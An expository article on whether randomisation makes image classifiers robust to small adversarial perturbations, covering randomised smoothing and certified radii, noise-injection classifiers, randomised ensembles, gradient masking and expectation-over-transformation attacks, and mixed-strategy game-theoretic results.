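# Does randomisation make classifiers more robust? Smoothed and unsmoothed models under small adversarial perturbations

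## Small perturbations, smoothed classifiers and randomised classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the classifier err. The usual example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each number in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The two pictures look alike to a person, but the change altered the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, which, as OpenAI describes it, recognises a gibbon with high confidence.

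Changes this small can fool a classifier because there are so many of them. Suppose part of a classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight, of average size m, and adds up the results. If every input number moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, and for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels n is about 150,000. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel. For the same reason, training with random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the noise, against 89.4% for a network trained without it. The defences discussed here add noise when the model classifies an input, whether or not it was also trained with noise.

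A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers fix a maximum size, called the radius or budget, small enough that the right label should stay the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it uses an L-infinity radius of 4/255. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight steps out of 255. An L2 radius lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via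 Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) estimates that an L2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, because changing all 3,072 colour values of a picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

### What it means to degrade gracefully

A classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score as its label. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the scoring function a soft classifier and the labelling function a hard classifier. The distinction matters because a small change in the scores can change the label, as when the score for "cat" drops from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem.

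Each input has its own breaking point, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct label. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, against perturbation size. Robust accuracy falls gradually as perturbations grow because breaking points differ between inputs. The curves of two models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 radius away from the leaderboard's value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking, so a comparison at one radius is a poor guide to which model declines more slowly.

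A model degrades gracefully if it has a shallow slope on such a curve, meaning that it loses little accuracy, or gains little error, as perturbations grow. The slope has to be read alongside the accuracy on clean (unperturbed) inputs. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside image classification in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They took models that predict a vehicle's path, averaged each model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, and measured the average distance between predicted and actual positions. On data from German roundabouts, a model called ADAPT had an error of 0.54 metres on clean inputs and 0.75 metres under the largest attack without smoothing. Smoothing with heavy noise on the vehicle's positions gave errors of 3.54 and 3.57 metres, so the slope was almost flat but the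 error was far worse throughout. Smoothing with light noise on the control inputs, such as acceleration, gave errors of 0.49 and 0.57 metres, a line both flatter and lower than the one without smoothing.

Unsmoothed image classifiers set a high standard for comparison. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255. Much of its robustness comes from adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs. The best model without such training classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly.

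### Three ways to use noise or chance

An invented example with a single number as its input is enough to show how the constructions differ. The base classifier is the ordinary model to which a defence adds noise, voting or random selection. Here it returns "cat" below 1 and "dog" above 1, except between 0.20 and 0.25, where it wrongly returns "dog" instead of "cat". The input is 0. An attacker who may move it by up to 0.3 can move it to 0.22 and get the wrong label.

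A smoothed classifier returns the class that its base classifier gives most often over random noise around the input. In the formula of Cohen and colleagues,

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

f is the base classifier, c runs over the classes, and η is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Take σ = 0.5 in the example. The base classifier then returns "cat" for 94% of noisy copies of 0, for 90% of noisy copies of 0.22, inside the pocket, and for 56% of noisy copies of 0.9. The share of votes slides down while the label stays "cat", and the label flips only at about 0.98.

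Smoothing helps here largely because the pocket is thin. If the base classifier returned "dog" everywhere above 0.2, the smoothed classifier would also flip at 0.2. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that smoothing a linear two-class classifier does not change its predictions.

An exact smoothed classifier g always gives the same input the same answer, because the probability in the formula is a fixed number for each input. Randomness enters only because nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running many noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and counting votes, and their procedure abstains when the leading class is not far enough ahead. In one ImageNet experiment, it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. In the invented example, a simple majority over 101 noisy copies of 0.9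 is wrong about one time in ten, and over 1,001 copies about three times in 100,000.

A noise-injection classifier adds noise once per query and returns the resulting answer. Given the input 0, it returns "cat" on 94% of queries and "dog" on the other 6%. A smoothed classifier differs only in that it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of copies from one upwards. It also builds fixed-seed versions of randomised defences, which are deterministic because they use the same random draws every time.

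A randomised ensemble draws one of its models at random to answer each query. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) specifies that the draw does not depend on the input. Suppose the example also had a second model, whose pocket lies between −0.25 and −0.20 instead, and a fair coin decided which model answers. An ordinary ensemble would add the two models' scores and return the class with the highest total.

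### The attacker moves before the draw

For a classifier whose answers vary, "right" and "wrong" become probabilities. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, define the adversarial risk of a randomised classifier h at radius ε as

$$R_\epsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\;\Pr\big(h(x')\neq y\big)\right].$$

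The innermost term is the probability, over the classifier's own random draw, that its answer to the perturbed input x′ differs from the right label y. The supremum, in effect a maximum, represents an attacker who chooses the x′ within ε of x that makes this probability largest. The outer expectation averages over inputs and their labels. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) sets up the attacker's problem in the same way. For a deterministic classifier the inner probability is 0 or 1, so the adversarial risk is one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack.

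In the formula, the attacker chooses a single perturbation before the random draw. An attacker who saw the draw first could fit the perturbation to it, and the example shows how much that would help.

| Classifier in the example | Error on the clean input | Worst error within 0.3, draw still to come | Worst error within 0.3, draw already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% |
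| Exact smoothed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise-injection classifier | 6% | 12% | 52% |
| Randomised ensemble | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The word "randomisation" covers three different things here. Averaging over noise removes the flaw in the smoothed classifier, and it works without hiding anything from the attacker. Making one random draw per query itself causes the 6% error on the clean input. Hiding that draw from the attacker lowers the worst error from 52% to 12% for noise injection and from 100% to 50% for the ensemble, because no single perturbation reaches both pockets.

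*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that, without an attacker, the lowest achievable ordinary error is the same whether one randomises over a family of classifiers or picks one. Randomising also gives no advantage if the attacker moves after the classifier is drawn, because the ensemble's risk is then the average of its members' risks, which cannot be lower than the best member's. Any advantage over the best member has to come from the attacker moving before the draw, which is why part of this literature uses mixed strategies from game theory.

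### Attacks, and attacks that fail

Adversarial risk assumes a perfect attacker, but experiments can only use real attacks. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model and the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draw, as in the formula above. A black-box attack only sends inputs and observes outputs. Black-box attacks are usually weaker. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that their best models resisted black-box attacks considerably better than they resisted the strongest gradient-based attacks. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in use, including its randomness.

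Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. If a nudge takes the input outside the allowed radius, PGD moves it back to the nearest point within that radius.

Noise interferes with this procedure because the gradient direction changes with every draw, so a direction computed from one draw may be useless against the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker samples many draws at each step, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, so the attack works against the defence's expected behaviour. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* describes the same idea as estimating the true gradient by repeated sampling.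 The estimate can still be noisy if there are few samples.

An attacker who skips this step may wrongly conclude that a model is robust. A defence that looks strong because attacks fail to find errors that exist is said to show gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and the seventh in part. One of the nine was stochastic activation pruning, which switches off parts of the network at random. Its designers had written that it "has more freedom to deceive the adversary". Under an attack that averaged over the randomness, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.031, roughly 8/255.

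Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking, such as black-box attacks beating white-box ones or random search finding errors that gradient attacks miss. Another symptom, which bears directly on graceful degradation, is that a larger radius brings the attacker no more success. This can happen because the model is stable or because the attack has stalled. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a randomised defence now have to run a series of these checks, but passing them is weak evidence of robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes the usual five checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking.

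These difficulties led Croce and colleagues to exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard. They argue that EOT is often effective but sometimes insufficient, and that robust accuracy needs a different definition when answers vary from run to run. The largest standard comparison of robust models therefore omits most of the defences in question, so the evidence has to come from separate experiments with attacks that vary in strength. Each experiment gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower the measured figure.

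A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a given size (the certified radius) changes the prediction. Some certificates hold only with high probability. The question here is how models behave without a certificate.

Even under small perturbations, smoothed and randomised models often lose accuracy more slowly than their base classifiers, and researchers have offered three explanations. Averaging may be responsible, because a vote over many noisy copies of the input changes slowly as the input moves and is little affected by small pockets of error. Unpredictability may be responsible, because an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the random draw cannot tailor it to every possible outcome. Or randomness may be unnecessary, because some fixed classifier, possibly one built from the same parts, would do at least as well.

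## The case that averaging over noise makes predictions stable

A base classifier can change its answer completely over a tiny distance, as the one in the earlier example did at the edge of its pocket. But the share of noisy copies that it assigns to a class is an average over noise, so it changes gradually as the input moves, and its maximum rate of change depends only on the size of the noise. If this is why smoothed classifiers lose accuracy slowly, secrecy does not contribute to the effect.

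### A limit on the slope

Let h(x) be the base classifier's score for one class, a number between 0 and 1. For a hard classifier the score is 1 where the classifier returns that class and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed score ĥ(x) is the average of h(x + η) over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ, which for a hard classifier is the class's share of the vote. Moving the input slides the bell curve across a fixed landscape of scores, so one can find the slope of ĥ by differentiating the bell curve and leaving h alone. In a direction u of length 1, the slope is

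$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\eta)\,(u\cdot\eta)\big].$$

Here u·η is the component of the noise along u, an ordinary bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ. Noise that points along u enters the average with a plus sign, and noise that points the other way enters with a minus sign. The slope is therefore largest if h is 1 for all the noise on the plus side and 0 for all the noise on the minus side. That leaves the positive half of a bell curve, which contributes σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives

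$$\big|u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\approx\;\frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

The only assumption about the base classifier is that its scores lie between 0 and 1, and the limit does not depend on the number of pixels. With σ = 0.5, the vote share can change by at most about 0.8 per unit of L2 distance, so a perturbation of length 0.1 moves it by at most 8 percentage points.

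In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) first derive a constant twice as large, √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. Their proof assumes only that the score's absolute value is at most 1, so it allows a score of −1 on the minus side. A score that cannot go below 0 can add nothing on that side, which halves the constant.

Ordinary networks have slope limits too, but most are too loose to be useful. A quick way to calculate one is to multiply the limits of the separate layers, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled slopes, describe the result as typically far too pessimistic. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) report a product of about 23 billion for a 110-layer image classifier trained without noise,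 while a search close to actual inputs gave an estimated slope of 235. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would cap this slope, measured over all the class scores together, at about 1.1.

The limit also applies to noise-injection classifiers, because their probability of answering correctly equals the correct class's vote share. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* proves that an L2 change of length a shifts the answer probabilities by at most 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Adversarial risk exceeds ordinary error by at most this amount. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 20 percentage points for a = 0.25 and 38 points for a = 0.5.

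### From the slope to a certified radius

With two classes, a smoothed classifier changes its label when the leading class's vote share falls to one half. Suppose the share is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. The share can fall by at most 0.8 per unit of distance, so a perturbation must have size at least 0.5 to change the label. This estimate is too low, because the share can fall at the maximum rate only where the vote is evenly split. Where only 1% of noisy copies go to the wrong class, the rate is at most 0.027/σ, about a fifteenth of the maximum.

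Cohen and colleagues take this into account. For two classes, their certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where p is the leading class's vote share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. To prove it, they look for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the input moves by some perturbation δ, among all those with vote share p at the original input. The move makes noisy copies far ahead in the direction of δ more common and copies behind rarer. The worst base classifier therefore has all its errors as far ahead as possible, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary must cut off a share 1 − p of the noisy copies, which places it at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Once the input reaches it, the vote is even. Every other base classifier with the same vote at the start does at least as well.

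Salman and colleagues derive the same radius from a limit on the slope. They prove that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)), the vote share expressed as a number of standard deviations, has a slope of at most 1/σ. The table compares this result with what follows from the 0.4/σ limit alone.

| Leading class's vote share | Steepest possible slope | Distance guaranteed by the 0.4/σ limit | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
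| 60% | 0.39/σ | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 75% | 0.32/σ | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| 90% | 0.18/σ | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 99% | 0.03/σ | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 99.9% | 0.003/σ | 1.25σ | 3.09σ |

With more than two classes, the radius depends on the runner-up's share as well:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The two-class form remains valid if all the other classes are treated as one, but it can give a much smaller certified radius than the full formula. For example, a class with 45% of the vote has no certified radius in the two-class form, but the full formula gives 0.58σ if its strongest rival has only 10%.

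Cohen and colleagues do not know p, so they use a lower bound estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, which limits the radius they can certify. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, that radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere. Sampling also lets an attacker move an input to just inside the radius, where the vote is close to even, and make the procedure abstain often, even though the exact smoothed classifier would still return the right label.

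### Stability beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues also prove that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares would, once smoothed, give a different label. The smoothed version of a real base classifier may be stable over a larger radius, and in one simple case that radius is far larger.

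Suppose a base classifier on a line errs only between 0.2 and 0.3. It classifies an input at 0 correctly, but a perturbation of 0.25 makes it misclassify. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, about 7% of the noisy copies of 0 land in the error interval, so the correct class gets 93% of the vote. When the input moves to 0.25, about 8% land there and the correct class still gets 92%. This is its lowest share anywhere on the line, so no perturbation changes the smoothed label. Yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.93), or about 0.74.

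The radius is so short because a very different base classifier could have the same vote at 0. Suppose this second classifier errs everywhere beyond 0.74. It also gets 93% of the noisy copies of 0 right, but its share falls to 68% at 0.5, and the label flips at 0.74. A certificate based only on the vote at 0 has to hold for both classifiers, so it can't show how much more stable the first one is.

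A single sliver of wrong labels cannot change the smoothed prediction if it is narrower than about 1.35σ (0.67 in this example), because a bell curve centred on it then has less than half its weight inside. Many slivers are also harmless if they are fine, evenly spread and together take up less than half the line. Smoothing also removes thin slivers of correct labels, including any that contain the input itself, which is one reason smoothed classifiers lose accuracy on clean inputs.

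Cohen and colleagues looked for this extra stability in a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They attacked pictures that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, using perturbations larger than R. The attack succeeded on 17% of the pictures at 1.5R and on 53% at 2R. If the boundaries had been flat, as in the worst case, a good attack would have succeeded on nearly all the pictures at 1.5R.

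Some of this gap may come from the attack. Salman and colleagues argue that an attack on a smoothed classifier should lower the average score of the right class. An attack that instead raises the average loss over noisy copies searches for an input that fools the base classifier under most noise draws, which is less effective. With one noise draw per step, their own attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more draws, up to about 128, and narrowed the gap between certified and measured accuracy for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. So the figures of 17% and 53% are lower bounds on the share of those pictures an attacker could change.

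Delattre and colleagues explain part of the gap without appealing to weak attacks. The worst-case base classifier jumps from one class to the other at its boundary, while a neural network's scores have a finite slope. If the network's scores change by at most 4 per unit of distance and σ is 0.12, Delattre and colleagues' formula lowers the steepest possible slope of the smoothed score at an even vote from 3.3 to 2.8. The benefit vanishes when σ is large or the vote is nearly unanimous. On CIFAR-10, their adjusted radius came closer than the standard radius to the accuracy they measured under attack. But they could only estimate the slopes, so the adjusted radius is not a certificate. They also concede that their attack was not aimed at the smoothed classifier and probably overstates its robustness.

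Their measurements also suggest that some of the stability comes from training with noise rather than from averaging. Training with noise of σ = 0.5 lowered the estimated slope of the 110-layer network from 235 to 19, and training with σ = 1.0 lowered it to 3.8, both before any averaging. Comparing a smoothed classifier with a network trained without noise therefore mixes the two effects. To isolate the effect of averaging, the smoothed classifier has to be compared with its own noise-trained base classifier.

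### A straight boundary stays where it was

Smoothing does not change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy copies of an input fall on the same side of the boundary as the input. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues is also exact for this classifier, with a radius equal to the input's distance from the boundary.

The slope limit holds here, as it does everywhere. With the input at 0, a straight boundary at 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the vote share of the correct class declines smoothly from 58% at 0 to 50% at 0.1. The score now changes gradually, but the label is no more stable because it still changes at 0.1. The label's stability depends on the class's lead divided by the slope, and smoothing a linear classifier reduces both in proportion. Smoothing helps only where it flattens the slope more than it shrinks the lead, as it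 does around a sliver.

Brau and colleagues make a similar distinction between being robust and being certifiable. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but it is not robust if that distance is small. A network trained with heavy augmentation may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. The slope limit makes every smoothed classifier certifiable. Whether smoothing also makes a classifier more robust depends on the shape of the base classifier's errors.

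### Why there are errors so close by

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect errors under random noise with errors under attack. Their main tool is a classical result about Gaussian noise, the isoperimetric inequality. If a base classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then half of all the noisy copies lie within

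$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. For μ = 1% this distance is 2.33σ, whatever the classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proposed that such geometry explains why very accurate models remain easy to fool.

The distance to the nearest error is small compared with the noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it by 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error, which is less than a twentieth of the distance the noise moved them. Random changes mostly cancel along any one direction, so errors that make up 1% of the noisy copies can be close to most of them.

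The figure of 2.33σ also appears in the table above, as the certified radius for a vote share of 99%. The figures match because a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) is the extreme case in both theorems. Among all error sets of a given size, a half-space keeps the typical noisy copy furthest from an error, while slivers and scattered pockets bring errors closer to most copies. For the smoothed classifier, a half-space is the worst case, and any other shape leaves at least as much stability. So with 1% of errors under noise, the typical noisy copy is at most 2.33σ from fooling the base classifier, and the original image is at least 2.33σ from changing the smoothed label. The gap between these two distances grows as the errors become more broken up.

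Ford and colleagues found little evidence that real errors are broken up into small, separate regions. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, they compared the distance from each clean image to the nearest error they could find with the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to that expected for a flat boundary. In many two-dimensional slices through the space of images, an error found by random noise and an error found by attack also lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This evidence suggests that nearby errors are common but often belong to large regions, which smoothing does not remove.

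A decision boundary that looks flat at one noise level can still shift under smoothing at a higher one. For example, the nearest boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier might be 0.2 from the input and bend gently away in all sideways directions, receding by 0.8 at a distance of 27.7. On a plot of that width it would look almost straight. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, nearly all of it sideways, so most noisy copies land where the boundary has receded by about 0.8. The smoothed boundary then lies about 1.0 from the input. With σ = 0.1 it would move only from 0.2 to about 0.23, and the original boundary would look flat. If the boundary bent the other way, smoothing would bring it closer, and with σ = 0.5 the smoothed classifier would get even the clean input wrong. This may be why Ford and colleagues saw mostly flat boundaries while many of Cohen and colleagues' certified pictures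 survived attacks at 1.5R and 2R, though weak attacks could also explain some of the difference.

Ford and colleagues have better evidence that errors under noise and errors under attack rise and fall together. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 let a model tolerate more noise, and training with noise moderately improved robustness to attacks. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including random resizing and padding of the image, did not improve performance under Gaussian noise. However, an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better without becoming more accurate under noise.

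### What the base classifier and the noise have to provide

The stability guarantee depends on the vote share, and the slope limit does not make that share high. A base classifier that gets only 55% of a picture's noisy copies right has a two-class certified radius of 0.13σ. One trained on clean pictures may do worse, because noisy pictures are unlike its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier with the same level of noise, σ, that they use for smoothing. This only partly solves the problem. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures, whereas ordinary training gave 95% on clean test pictures.

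Salman and colleagues show how much certified accuracy depends on the base classifier. They kept the smoothing procedure and network designs of Cohen and colleagues, but trained on noisy copies of pictures that they had first perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. The share of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly with a certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. The slope limit at any given σ was the same for both sets of models. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier brought a smaller gain, because it does not train the network to classify noisy pictures correctly.

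A base classifier can tolerate more noise in larger pictures. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 turns each old pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger picture can therefore take four times the σ for the same visible damage, and its certified radii grow accordingly. Cohen and colleagues point out that this addresses the concern that a fixed L2 radius means less as pictures get larger.

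The noise also has to suit the perturbation. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction and certifies a ball in the L2 norm. Salman and colleagues convert an L2 radius into an L-infinity one by dividing it by the square root of the number of colour values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. An L2 radius of 0.435 then becomes an L-infinity radius of 2/255, and their best model had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at that radius. Certifying the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, which takes a vote share of about 99.98% when σ = 0.5. For ImageNet at 4/255, the required L2 radius is about 6.1, or 12σ at the same noise level, far more than any feasible number of noisy copies could certify. A smoothed classifier may still resist many L-infinity attacks of that size, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

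## The case that an unpredictable classifier is harder to fool

Unpredictability could explain why noise-injection classifiers and randomised ensembles resist attack, as long as the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the random draw. It cannot explain the stability of an exact smoothed classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

### Early defences that relied on chance

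Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The first resized each picture from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330. The second placed the result at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and filled the rest with zeros. Together, the steps allowed 12,528 arrangements of each picture. The networks needed no retraining. They had classified all the clean test pictures correctly without the random steps, and with the steps they still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% correctly.

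Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack which takes many small steps fits its perturbation so closely to one network that resizing or shifting the image would spoil it. Their first results supported this. Randomly resizing and shifting the images raised the accuracy of a network called Inception-v3 from 0% to 96.9% under one such attack. The defence helped less against a cruder attack that takes a single large step, raising accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4% at the largest perturbation size.

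In these tests the attacker did not know about the random steps. Xie and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about them but prepared for one arrangement or a fixed set of arrangements. The researchers thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 arrangements at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, lists a version of the defence that added an adversarially trained network in second place. According to Xie and colleagues, 107 teams took part, and adversarial training alone would have come 56th.

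An attacker using expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the possible arrangements. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. This probably worked because the same network receives nearly the same picture in every arrangement, so a perturbation that fools it in many arrangements will fool it in most of the others. A large number of possible draws therefore offers protection only if the draws also differ in their weaknesses.

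### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies shows how randomising can help when each option has a different weakness. Two players each secretly place a coin heads or tails up, then reveal them together. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable loses every time, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does. If the player who wants the coins to differ instead shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent can win 60% of the games by always showing heads.

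Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a pure equilibrium neither player chooses at random, while in a mixed equilibrium either player may. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, and in its only mixed equilibrium each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues apply the game to classifiers. Suppose two models classify an input correctly, and an attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. A defender who always uses the same model loses every time, because the attacker knows which model it is, but one who picks either model with equal probability loses only half the time. With M models, no two of which can be fooled by the same perturbation, the attacker succeeds on average once in M attempts. The randomised ensemble in the earlier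 example, with one pocket of errors on each side of the input, was a game of matching pennies with M = 2.

### From fixed strategies to mixed ones

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether real classification problems have the same structure. They considered two classes and an attacker who can move each input a limited distance. The attacker always moves identical inputs of the same class to the same place. The attacker's score is the share of errors minus a penalty for attacking. The penalty is a weight λ, between 0 and 1, multiplied by either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved.

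Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. For example, if the inputs of the two classes form two overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input as far as possible towards the other class, including inputs that will never cross the boundary. The best boundary then stays where it was, and neither side has a reason to change. An attacker penalised for every move would not move the inputs that will never cross.

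Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists when the penalty applies. The attacker's best strategy is to move only the inputs that lie close enough to the boundary to cross it. The strip on each side of the boundary then holds inputs from the wrong class, so the defender does best to swap the labels in the two strips. But the swap creates new boundaries, which changes the attacker's best strategy. Adversarial training faces the same problem, because once a model is trained against one attack, the attacker has a reason to switch to another.

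Their remedy is to use both classifiers. The original answers a query with probability α, and the one with swapped strips answers otherwise. A perturbation that carries an input over the old boundary now works only if the original answers. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any original classifier and suitable values of α, the attacker's best score is lower against this mixture than against the original alone. In an illustrated example, the attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but creates four new ones, which leaves seven. The mixture makes six of the eight attacks work only half the time and creates three new ones that also work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

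This proof relies heavily on the penalty. When the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each input moved, α must be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. Fooling only the second classifier then gains the attacker 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker does not target that classifier's new weak points. If λ is 0.1, the second classifier must answer fewer than 10% of queries, and as λ approaches zero the permitted range of α disappears. The attacker usually studied in this field faces no such penalty, and the theorem does not show that a mixture is better against that attacker.

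In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues drop the penalty and let both sides randomise. Under mild conditions on the loss, they prove that the lowest adversarial risk a defender can approach by mixing classifiers, when the attacker knows the mixture, equals the highest risk an attacker can force by committing to a random attack before the defender chooses. Strategies arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium therefore always exist, and an exact equilibrium exists whenever the defender has a finite number of classifiers to choose from. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different version of the game.

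In their own example, half of all inputs are at 0 and belong to class A, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all belonging to class B. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. One classifier returns B only below −½, and the other only above ½. Under attack, each classifier gets every input wrong. If one of the two is chosen at random with equal probability, an attacker moving an input from 0 must guess which direction will work, and succeeds half the time. The attacker can still move inputs at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers return A. The adversarial risk is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, compared with 1 for either classifier alone.

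This mixture beats both of its members but not every fixed classifier, since one that always returns A has a risk of only ½. With two classes, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as a given mixture, but this may not be true with more classes. The benefit of mixing therefore depends on which fixed classifiers the defender can build.

Meunier and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Mixtures of several networks were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, without losing accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

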